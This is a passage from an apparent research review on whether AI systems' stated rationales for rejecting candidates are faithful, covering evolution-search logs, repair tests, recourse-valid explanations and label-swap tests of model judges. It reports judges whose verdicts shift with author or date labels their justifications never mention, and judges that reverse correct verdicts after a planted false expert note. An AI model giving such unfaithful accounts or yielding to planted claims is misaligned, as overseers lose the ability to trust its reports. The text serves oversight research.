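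DREAM also shows why it can be useful to reject plans and their executions separately. Many searches score the two together, so they discard a good plan if the calculation that follows contains a mistake. DREAM scores the plans first, keeps the best ones and then tries several executions of each. If an execution fails, the system can reject it and keep the plan.

Its reasons for rejecting a plan are still based on estimates. To train the model that scores plans and executions, the researchers had a language model continue from each step five times and labelled the step bad if no attempt reached the right answer. A plan that leads to a correct answer 20% of the time would therefore get a bad label about 33% of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The label depends on both the quality of the plan and the ability of the model completing it.

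### What 121 evolution runs discarded

Pelleriti and colleagues collected a dataset, EvoTrace, that lets researchers examine many rejected programs. It covers 121 runs on 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and ten come from AtCoder programming contests. Five language models wrote the programs, and each run had 100 rounds of search. For each program, the dataset includes the full code, its parent program, the prompt, the score and any errors.

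A typical run produced about 100 programs, but the median chain of parents from the best program back to the starting program had a depth of only six on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the budget went on branches that contributed nothing to the best program. That may be slightly too strong, because prompts can include examples and summaries from elsewhere in the population, so a program with no descendants could still have supplied an idea.

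The searches also repeatedly reversed their own edits. About 30% of the lines the models added restored lines that earlier edits in the same family had deleted, typically about five rounds before. The paper calls these lines identical, but according to its appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, comments or spacing. In one run, an edit changed the cooling-rate setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Another edit changed it back a few rounds later, and the original value then disappeared and returned again. The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

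Restoring a deleted line can be the right choice, because a setting that works badly in one program may work well after other changes. But if nobody has recorded why the line was deleted, the model can't check whether the reason still applies. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted. Adding the score before and after each deletion would also supply a reason, with little extra work.

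A language model sorted the edits into nine types. Changes to numerical settings were the most common, but other types helped more. Edits that made the code more efficient had 1.6 times the odds of improving the score, as did edits that replaced part of the algorithm. Edits that added or removed an outside library had 3.6 times the odds, but this estimate is the least reliable of the three because it rests on only 104 edits and this was the only type for which the model's labels matched a human's poorly.

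The scores were sometimes misleading. On the contest problems, the systems selected programs by their score on public tests, but the contest organisers use private tests for the final ranking. The researchers took 30 runs and used the private tests to rescore each program that had become the best so far on the public tests. In nine runs, the public score rose while performance on the private tests fell. In another nine, both improved. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program scored 1,606 rating points higher on the private tests than its starting program, while ShinkaEvolve's scored 1,610 lower.

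In those nine runs, the recorded reason for preferring the final program was faithful, because the public score did help to decide, but it was a bad reason. The researchers rescored only the programs that had taken the lead, so it is unknown whether any of the discarded programs would have done better. Running the private tests on a sample of the discarded programs would answer that.

### Testing an explanation by replaying the search

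A log can point to a possible cause of an improvement but can't prove it. Suppose a program improves sharply just after a lesson about avoiding nested loops appears in the prompt. The lesson may have caused the improvement, or the model might have made it anyway. To find out, a researcher can restore the same parent program and prompt and run the model ten times, then delete the lesson and run it ten more times. If the improvement appears equally often in both sets of runs, the lesson probably made little difference.

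Pelleriti and colleagues built EvoReplay, a tool for experiments like this. It can rerun a saved prompt, change the model or the context, and remove parts of a program. In their main test, they chose 36 notable edits, mostly to study breakthroughs, and gave a model each edit's original prompt ten times.

The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs usually ran, and their median score was 76% of the original. This suggests that much of the success came from the prompt and the parent program, and some from luck. One replay began from an edit that had made a program worse. Its median result was 11% better than that edit's, so if a search had dropped the parent because of the edit, the decision would have been partly due to bad luck.

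Another experiment shows why a low score may be a poor reason to reject an idea. Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure s with numerical settings θ. The evaluator measures f(s(θ)), the score with one particular choice of settings. The potential of the structure is

f*(s) = max over θ of f(s(θ)),

the best score that any choice of settings could achieve. A low value of f(s(θ)) doesn't prove that f*(s) is low. When a search drops the program, it rejects the structure too, even if only the settings were bad.

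To estimate this potential, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of the runs and used a standard optimisation method to try 24 combinations of settings for each. This improved 22 of them. They compared 15 with the final result of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. On a problem about placing points in a triangle, the full run reached 0.521, while an earlier program reached 0.886 after tuning.

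The search had not necessarily rejected these programs, and some may have been ancestors of the winner. But the experiment suggests a way to check rejections with little compute. An overseer could take a few low-scoring programs with unusual structures, tune each one 24 times and see whether any outscores the winner, without relying on the model's opinion of those programs.

### Letting people inspect and overrule the search

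EvoMaestro is an interface that lets people inspect and redirect an evolution run. Before building it, Liang and colleagues interviewed eight engineers and researchers as they explored a finished ShinkaEvolve run with about 50 programs. Participants found it hard to work out which ideas the programs used. One said, "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Two found the short descriptions of edits most helpful, but the existing interface made these easy to miss. Participants also wanted overviews, better ways to compare programs and the ability to intervene.

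The resulting interface shows the population as a tree that grows outwards from the centre, with colours showing scores. It summarises the strategies that succeeded and failed, groups similar ideas and lets users ask a language model about any program. Users can suggest an edit in plain language, merge two programs or ban one from becoming a parent. An earlier system, ASSUAGE (2021), also let people guide several searches at once, but they had to choose from a fixed set of constraints.

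By default, EvoMaestro highlights programs that score at least 15% better than their parents. Users can also dim low scorers to reduce clutter. These settings help people find successes, but someone looking for a good idea that the system wrongly dropped would need to turn them off or change what the interface highlights. EvoMaestro can also highlight programs by how unusual they are, which would probably work better for finding wrongly dropped ideas.

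One of the paper's co-authors used the system for about 16 hours over a week to improve a program that routes traffic in a computer network. He noticed that the best program used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and told the model to keep searching until just before the limit. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500, and further changes brought it to 45,800. He also banned a program because its line of descent had grown complicated with little benefit. He could explain this pruning decision, but nobody can tell whether the line would have caught up without a second run that kept the program.

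Liang and colleagues then asked 12 people to use both EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's own interface, with a different task for each. Participants spent 25 minutes on each task and rated the interface afterwards. The table gives median ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the search (higher is better) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 7.0 | 5.0 |
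| Finding unusual programs (higher is better) | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Overall workload (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Own success at the task (lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The study asked participants to find a low-scoring program with a promising idea, and to look for programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. The paper reports how participants rated the interfaces but not how often they found the right programs, so it doesn't show whether people can detect bad rejections. Participants found EvoMaestro more pleasant to use and thought it helped them understand the search, but they didn't think they had done the task any better. Three of the 12 had also taken part in the earlier interviews, which may have made them more favourable to the new design.

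Researchers could use EvoReplay to get the missing answers. They could include a low-scoring program that they know becomes excellent after tuning, ask participants to find neglected programs worth developing, and count how many choose it. They would also need to count the weak programs that participants wrongly choose, because an interface that makes every program seem promising would also do well on the first count.

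### Which recorded reasons made the decision?

In these systems, a single log entry can contain both the selection rule and text that had no part in it:

| What the log holds | Its part in the decision |
|---|---|
| A test result or evaluator score | Helps to decide, often together with chance and the scores of other programs |
| ShinkaEvolve's similarity comparison | Can lead directly to rejection |
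| The description of an edit | Explains why the model proposed the program, before anyone knew its score |
| The value agent's score in SWE-Search | Enters the formula that chooses branches |
| The value agent's explanation | Guides later attempts, and may or may not influence the score |
| The arguments in SWE-Search's debate | Form part of the input to the final choice, but their individual effects are unknown |
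| A chat explanation in EvoMaestro | Comes after the program and its score, and affects the search only if a person acts on it |
| A user's ban in EvoMaestro | Removes the program from future selection of parents, whatever the user's reason |

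## Does fixing the stated defect change the decision?

The repair test takes a rejected candidate, adds the feature X that the model's rationale listed as missing, and has the model choose again. Because a model may change its choice after almost any edit, the test needs comparisons that separate the effect of adding X from the effect of changing the text at all.

### A film with no date of death

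Rastogi ran the test on questions that came with several candidate answers and a short profile of each. Models rarely give a reason for ruling out a candidate unless asked, so Rastogi asked for one. In a pilot with 40 questions, the models gave a reason 20.8% of the time without prompting and 72.5% of the time when asked.

One question asks whether the director of The Hole (1960) or the director of Nootrukku Nooru died later. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was given six candidates and correctly chose Nootrukku Nooru. It ruled out The Hole in the Wall, a silent film from 1921, because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010. The sentence was false and came from another film's profile, but it still fixed the stated defect, because the model's only stated reason was that the information was missing.

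For comparison, Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and tried both sentences on The Subterraneans, a candidate the model had not mentioned:

| Sentence added | Profile it went into | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nootrukku Nooru |
| Director's death | The Hole in the Wall | The Hole in the Wall |
| A season of Chilean football | The Hole in the Wall | Nootrukku Nooru |
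| Director's death | The Subterraneans | Nootrukku Nooru |
| A season of Chilean football | The Subterraneans | Nootrukku Nooru |

The model changed its choice only when the missing fact was added to the profile it had objected to. Each version was a fresh prompt that didn't include the earlier objection, so consistency with that objection can't explain the change. The new choice was wrong, however, because the question isn't about The Hole in the Wall. That would have been a much better reason to reject the profile than the missing fact.

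### What moved the choices

The main study tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,264 questions, in three runs. Run A used three models and four candidates per question, run B used the other three models, and run C repeated run A's models with six candidates. To compare two edits, Rastogi counted the questions on which only one of them moved the choice to the edited candidate. In run A, for example, only the missing-fact edit did so on 25 questions and only the irrelevant-sentence edit did so on 7, giving an odds ratio of 25/7, or 3.57. The p-values below are corrected for twelve comparisons.

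| Edits compared | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1.00) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 to 18 (p = 1.00) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
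| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.00) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The 25 to 7 result is the best evidence that the content of the stated reason matters, and it holds when any one model is left out. But the same comparison did not reach significance in run C and did not replicate in run B. Run B was too small to rule out an effect of the same size, and all its models belong to or build on the Qwen family, so it was a weak test of whether the result generalises.

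Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect the effect of the missing fact at an unmentioned candidate. This effect was not significant after correction in run A. It was significant in run C, but only because of one model, Mistral. The comparison of where the missing fact went was also significant after correction in run C, but not once Rastogi excluded rejections that merely ranked the rival below the chosen answer.

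The strongest result is that, in run C, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice far more often when it was added to the rejected candidate's profile than to the unmentioned candidate's. This may be because a model asked what it ruled out usually names its second choice, which a small change can turn into its first. Before any edit, the models in run C gave the rejected candidate a little over twice the probability of the unmentioned one. When Rastogi looked only at questions where the two started out closer, the effect still appeared, but on just nine informative questions and almost entirely in Llama. Whatever the cause, without the irrelevant sentence for comparison, Rastogi would have attributed to the stated reason some changes that any edit could have produced.

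Most repairs did not change the model's choice. On questions about which of two dates came first, roughly one in ten did. This low rate is weak evidence against the stated reasons, because Rastogi left out every question where the rejected candidate was the right answer, so a model that kept its choice after the repair was often correct.

### False complaints and a faulty parser

The repair test works only if X is really missing. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, as described earlier, so there is nothing to supply in those cases. That share was nearly the same whether or not anyone had asked for a reason.

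Models make false complaints in code review too. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a reviewing model that rejected a patch, claiming that the tests had failed, but cited as evidence a line showing that they had passed. The model had apparently confused the test results with the bug report, which described the failure before the patch. This mistake accounted for 10 of the 61 wrong rejections by the smallest reviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model, and none of those by the two larger models.

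In 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, Rastogi's program for extracting the model's choice originally picked the candidate that the model had just rejected. After the football sentence, for instance, Llama named Nootrukku Nooru and then explained why it had ruled out The Hole in the Wall, but the program recorded The Hole in the Wall as its choice. With this error, six of the twelve comparisons would have passed correction instead of four.

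Rastogi also measured the probability that each model gave to each candidate when it had to answer with a single letter. For The Hole in the Wall, this probability rose from 0.055 to 0.079 after the repair and to 0.089 after the football sentence, although only the repair changed the written answer. Across the study, the missing fact had more effect than the irrelevant sentence on both measures, but the two measures usually gave different results for the effect of a sentence's position. Three attempts to explain this difference failed.

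### Why the original cause stays unknown

Even if fixing the stated defect always changed the decision, that would not explain the original decision. Suppose the model in the sorting example rejected C only because it read D last, and someone fixes C's fault with ordered lists. The improved program might be good enough to overcome the disadvantage of being read first. The model would then switch to C after the repair, even though reading order had caused the original rejection.

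The repair test compares decisions about two different inputs. It can show that the model responds to X once X is added, but not that the absence of X produced the first decision. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a similar doubt, that many tests of explanations may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

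In Rastogi's study, a switch could also mean that the added sentence made the candidate more noticeable, or that the model tends to choose profiles with more family relations and dates. The repairs also read more naturally to the models than the irrelevant sentences did. On the one-third of questions where the two were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio in run A fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

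People have the same problem. Rastogi cites a 2005 experiment in which researchers had people choose between two faces, then secretly handed them the one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed. The others gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

### When several reasons are each enough

A repair can also fail to change a decision even when the stated reason is true. Arunkumar (2026) studied this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, using rule systems that can deny a request on several independent grounds.

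In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B, an open model, explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be denied again because it still owns the home.

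Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would get the request approved, without changing what the person is asking for. More formally, let x be the original application and D the decision. Let Δ be the set of facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request itself. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is an application y such that

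D(y) = allow, and y differs from x only in Δ.

We can work this out from the rules before any model writes an explanation, by listing every minimal set of facts that is enough for a denial on its own. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from each set. For the family, the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets is not recourse-valid. It must also cite the home.

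Fixing one reason is sometimes enough to reverse a denial with several, because the rules share a condition. Suppose one rule excludes students under 18 and another excludes students without a sponsor. Both exclude a 17-year-old student without a sponsor, but neither would apply if that person stopped being a student. Arunkumar tested seven rule systems, four from computer access control and three from US benefits. In six of them, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons had no single reason whose correction would reverse the decision.

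Twenty models then wrote explanations of denials from these systems. On denials that fell under several rules, the five frontier models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44% to 97%, and smaller open models from 23% to 70%. Every group did worse as the number of reasons for a denial increased. With four or more reasons, the frontier models averaged 84% and the small open models 12%.

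Checking whether the cited reasons were correct did not reveal these failures. Given two explanations, only one of which would reverse the denial if followed, this check picked the right one about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% still led to a denial when followed.

Language-model judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. On that question, GPT-6 Luna would pick the right explanation from such a pair 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, though a third judge would do so only 67% of the time.

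Telling the models to name every rule that caused the denial also helped, raising the small open models' rates to between 55% and 91%. A separate prompt asking three of them what the person should change made almost no difference, and following their advice exactly led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. Recourse validity is a generous standard because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests.

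These models were explaining a rule system's decisions, and the frontier models' high scores show that they can usually find all the relevant rules when they are given the rules. The scores don't show that the models report their own reasons faithfully, because a model explaining its own choice has no such list to read.

### A program that fails two tests

The family's problem arises whenever a candidate has more than one serious fault. Suppose a fifth sorting program, E, loses duplicates and crashes on an empty list. A reviewing model rejects E because it loses duplicates, and would reject any program with either fault.

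| Version of E | Keeps duplicates | Handles an empty list | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | Reject |
| Duplicates fixed | Yes | No | Reject |
| Empty list fixed | No | Yes | Reject |
| Both fixed | Yes | Yes | Keep |

The model still rejects E after the stated defect, losing duplicates, is fixed, because E also mishandles the empty list. It also rejects the version with only the empty list fixed, which shows that losing duplicates is enough for a rejection. The stated reason was therefore true and sufficient, but not necessary.

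An experimenter can handle this by fixing all the known faults and then putting back only the one the model named. If the model still rejects the result, the named fault is enough to cause a rejection. This is easy for E, which has two faults, but harder for a large program whose other faults nobody has found.

A model that has to return one program may still prefer D after someone repairs C, because D works too. Asking the model whether it would accept the repaired C on its own, as well as whether it now prefers C to D, is therefore more informative.

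### Testing the reasons frontier models give for their own decisions

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on decisions made by the explaining model itself, using eight versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. In one task, a model read 18 facts about a client, chose one of 13 financial advisors and named the three facts that had influenced its choice most. In the other, it rated how risky a prompt was and named the prompt's three riskiest features.

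The researchers tested whether a fact was necessary by changing only that fact, asking again three times and counting how often the decision changed. They tested whether it was sufficient by keeping that fact, hiding the other changeable information and counting how often the decision stayed the same.

The model's stated reasons were informative. In the advisor task, changing its top-ranked fact changed the decision 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third. But in 57.6% of cases, at least one fact the model had not named was more necessary than the weakest one it had named. The same comparison for sufficiency gave 58.1%. For risky prompts, the figures were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency.

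The advisor figures may make the explanations look worse than they are. The comparison takes the highest score among 15 unnamed facts and the lowest among three named ones. Each score is based on only three trials, so chance can produce some apparent omissions. The prompts had at most four risky features, which left far fewer chances for such errors. A fact can also score low on necessity because another fact supports the same choice, just as repairing one of E's faults has no effect.

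More reasoning seemed to help. For GPT-5.4 in the advisor task, the share of answers that left out a more sufficient fact fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The model's ranking of its reasons did not improve as steadily.

### Earlier tests of explanations

Researchers had been editing inputs to test explanations for several years before this. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) reversed the order of the repair test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They first looked for inserted words that changed a model's answer, then checked whether its new explanation mentioned them.

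For example, one model judged that a description of a man in a black suit neither confirmed nor contradicted the phrase "a tall person in a suit". When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model reasonably switched its answer to "contradiction". But its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it did not mention the word "blue". The test found failures of this kind in up to 59% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The models were all versions of T5, which is very small by current standards, and Atanasova and colleagues warn that the figure is not an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

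In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether a reader can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. On yes-or-no questions, predictions from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations were right about 80% of the time, and explanations that people found more convincing were no more reliable.

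Models can also propose the edit themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then edit the input so that they would have predicted the opposite. On the income questions, 97% of the edits changed the prediction, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would work, only 36% of the edits changed the prediction. A model that says "I would have kept this program if it used less memory" may therefore be right that memory matters but wrong about how much less would have been enough.

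Some more recent evidence favours the models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often propose edits that change their decisions. It also reports that one prompting style made the edits more like human reasoning but less faithful.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps another model predict the explainer's behaviour on a similar case:

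gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement in accuracy, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people predict a model's behavior in new cases, though the size of the benefit depends on how researchers choose those cases.

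But between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study misled every model that used them. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 rejected swerving, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, even though the same principle applied.

### Repair tests in code and proof search

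Nobody appears to have published a controlled repair test inside a real code or proof search. Coding agents and provers often fix faults and try again, as LeanPlan's agent did after reading Lean's error messages. But they do this to get a working candidate, and they don't also make an irrelevant edit of the same size to see whether it would have changed the decision too.

The closest evidence on code comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a web framework, at three levels of effort. All had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a close comparison with the official fix. Of the 205 reviews that rejected a wrong patch, 146 named the defect that made it wrong, 23 named it in part and 36 named something else. Some of those 36 may have found a different real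 fault.

The reviewers' reasons for rejection were therefore mostly true, which does not establish that they were decisive. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 also described the defect. In those reviews, noticing it was not enough to produce a rejection. The reviewer may have decided that it didn't matter, which was sometimes defensible, because for 32 of the wrong patches the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. (Language models sorted the reviews into these categories, and no person checked their work.)

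Shen and colleagues did not repair the patches and resubmit them, but their setup would make that easy. They had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 unchanged patches a second time, and it gave each one the same verdict as before. If its verdicts are usually this stable, a change of verdict after a repair is unlikely to be random.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes something closer to a repair loop, but for research papers. The system revises a paper to address a reviewing model's criticisms, then has the model review it again. Revision resolved few of the weaknesses in the papers' ideas, and 17 objections to the ideas remained in the final reviews. A paper that repeats earlier work is hard to fix by rewriting, so the low rate doesn't mean that the objections were insincere. Where the remaining objections cited earlier papers, the researchers confirmed that those papers existed and supported the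 objections.

A controlled test in code would need four versions of the rejected program: the original, one with only the named fault fixed, one with an unrelated edit of about the same size, and one with every known fault fixed except the named one. EvoReplay, the tool for rerunning saved steps of program evolution, could supply the original prompts. The experimenter would also have to run the tests on each version, because fixing one fault can break something else in the program, whereas adding a sentence to a film's profile leaves the rest intact.

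Suppose a model searching for a proof abandons one line because it lacks a certain lemma, a smaller result that the proof would rely on. The experimenter could supply that lemma in one version and an unrelated lemma of similar length in another, then see which one brings the model back to the abandoned line. Lean could confirm that both lemmas are true, so this experiment, unlike Rastogi's, would not have to rely on false sentences.

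## Do model judges state what decided their verdicts?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores candidates or chooses between them. In many searches its verdict decides which candidate is kept (in SWE-Search, a model picks the final patch after a debate), and its written justification becomes the pruning rationale in the log. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded but Not Immune* that agents' work is now too plentiful, long and complex for people to grade by hand, so another model increasingly decides whether an agent succeeded. Someone who later asks why a search dropped a candidate may find only the judge's sentence or two about clarity or correctness.

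The repair test fixes the defect a judge named to check whether that defect decided the verdict. A cue test changes something the judge didn't mention and checks whether the verdict changes.

### Swapping the labels

In a cue test, an experimenter shows a judge two answers to the same question, each with a label such as its author or date, then swaps the labels and asks again. The answers and their order stay the same, so a judge that considers only quality should choose the same answer both times.

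Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of programs. In each pair, one program has the label "senior engineer" and the other "intern", and the judge sees the pair again with the labels swapped. It picks the first program both times on three pairs and the second program both times on another three. On the remaining four, it picks whichever program has the senior engineer's label. All 20 justifications discuss readability and speed, and none mentions the author. Two rates describe this judge:

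verdict shift rate = pairs on which the verdict changes / all pairs = 4/10 = 40%

cue acknowledgment rate = justifications that name the label / all justifications = 0/20 = 0%

Someone who read only the justifications could not tell the four pairs that the label decided from the other six.

### Dates, authors and education

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, using 100 pairs of explanations that people wrote for Reddit users, from ELI5, and 100 pairs of short stories, from LitBench. When the first explanation in each pair was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 of the 100 pairs. With the labels reversed, it chose the first in 42, a difference of 30 percentage points. Both models also favoured stories labelled as written by a human over stories labelled as written by a language model,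 by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its justifications.

The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but it reports differences, such as the one between 72 and 42, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the judge in the programming example had favoured the intern on two of the four pairs, the difference would be zero, although 40% of its verdicts would have changed. GPT-4o therefore changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs of explanations.

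In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: the answer's source and date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for dates and education when the judges compared stories, with shifts in percentage points.

| Judge | Shift towards the newer date | Justifications naming the date | Shift towards the educated author | Justifications naming education |
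|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

(GPT-4o's shifts for dates are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the same runs and should count only once.)

For factual explanations, two of the judges mentioned the labels more often in their justifications. Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its justifications and the author's education in 76%, while Gemma mentioned them in 46% and 58%. The date still shifted their choices by 32 and 37 points, but a reader could have noticed its possible influence in the justifications that mentioned it. The other four judges never mentioned the date and mentioned education at most 7% of the time.

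The gender label shifted the choices by at most about 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no justification mentioned it. The ethnicity label also had little net effect, yet Qwen named ethnicity in 46% of its justifications for explanations and Gemma in 25%. A judge can therefore mention a factor that had little net effect on its verdicts, as well as omit one that decided them.

High acknowledgment rates are hard to interpret because they cover all justifications, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. In the programming example, a completely open judge would name the author on the four pairs where it mattered, for a rate of 40%. Qwen's 57% could include many mentions on pairs where the date made no difference and still miss some where it did. A rate of zero is clearer because it means the judge never mentioned the label, even where the label changed the verdict.

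### Does a short justification have to mention everything?

Judges in both studies were prompted to give a verdict and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better", so their explanations were post-hoc. Being written in 2025 doesn't make a story better, so a judge could properly explain why a story was better without mentioning the date, even if the date had influenced its verdict. No short explanation can list every influence on a decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's step-by-step reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint in the prompt.

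These are good reasons not to treat every omission as a failure, but an omission misleads an overseer when changing the omitted factor would have reversed the verdict. Suppose a judge sees two programs labeled with their authors' job titles, keeps program D, and drops C because D "has a clearer structure". If it would keep D whatever the labels were, leaving them out of the rationale does no harm. But if it would have kept C with the labels swapped, the overseer will wrongly conclude from the log that C needed a clearer structure, and somebody may spend a day restructuring it.

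By this standard, GPT-4o's justifications left out something decisive on at least 30 of the 100 pairs of explanations. On the other pairs (at most 70), leaving out the date didn't matter. A more useful acknowledgment rate would be calculated only from the verdicts that the label changed.

Researchers also need a reliable way to recognise acknowledgments, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to detect admissions and compared its results with human labels on 100 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The detector found only 31% of the real admissions, and 36% of the admissions it reported were real, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) used two models to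 grade the same reasoning, and one of them gave higher rates for every model tested. Small differences between published rates may therefore come from the grader.

### Newer judges that can check the work

The judges in the label studies are old by current standards and could only read text. Brown and colleagues tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. After recording each judge's verdict on an agent's work, they added a sentence falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the dataset. Even a vague remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about 10%.

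In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there, and failed the agent anyway because of the expert's supposed opinion. In between 67% and 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then gave the opposite verdict. A panel of three language models, including Opus 4.7, one of the judges, classified the reversals. The study measured changes of verdict, not how often the judges reported following the note. But an overseer could catch many of these errors by comparing the judge's findings with its verdict, which isn't possible when a judge favours the newer of two stories without saying so.

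The Claude judges were more likely to give in to the expert's note on cases where they had taken more steps to investigate. Warning Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced the share of correct verdicts it reversed from 18% to 5%, but the share of initially wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

Newer models can also overlook evidence they are able to describe. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had judges check claims against written evidence and choose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side ("supports" or "refutes") about 30% of the time. Xu then gave each model the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether it pointed both ways. On the claims where they had wrongly chosen a side, the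 models answered yes about two-thirds of the time and quoted a passage for each direction. On claims where they had correctly chosen a side, they answered yes only about 10% of the time.

The models could therefore usually recognise the conflict, though this doesn't prove they had recognised it when they gave the verdict. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the 30% figure is less certain than the contrast between the two groups.

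### Detecting a flaw and describing it

A judge might also leave out the real reason because it can tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain what is wrong. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed a way to measure this by comparing three abilities:

- **Generator:** The model writes one answer, and the researchers measure its quality.
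- **Discriminator:** The model writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the one with the better estimate.
- **Critique:** The model writes two answers and a criticism of each. People judge whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

Each method produces an answer, so the researchers could measure all three on the same scale. Suppose the answers a model keeps as a discriminator win 65% of comparisons with its ordinary answers, while those kept based on its criticisms win 58%. This 7-point gap suggests that the model has information about the quality of its answers that it doesn't put into its criticisms.

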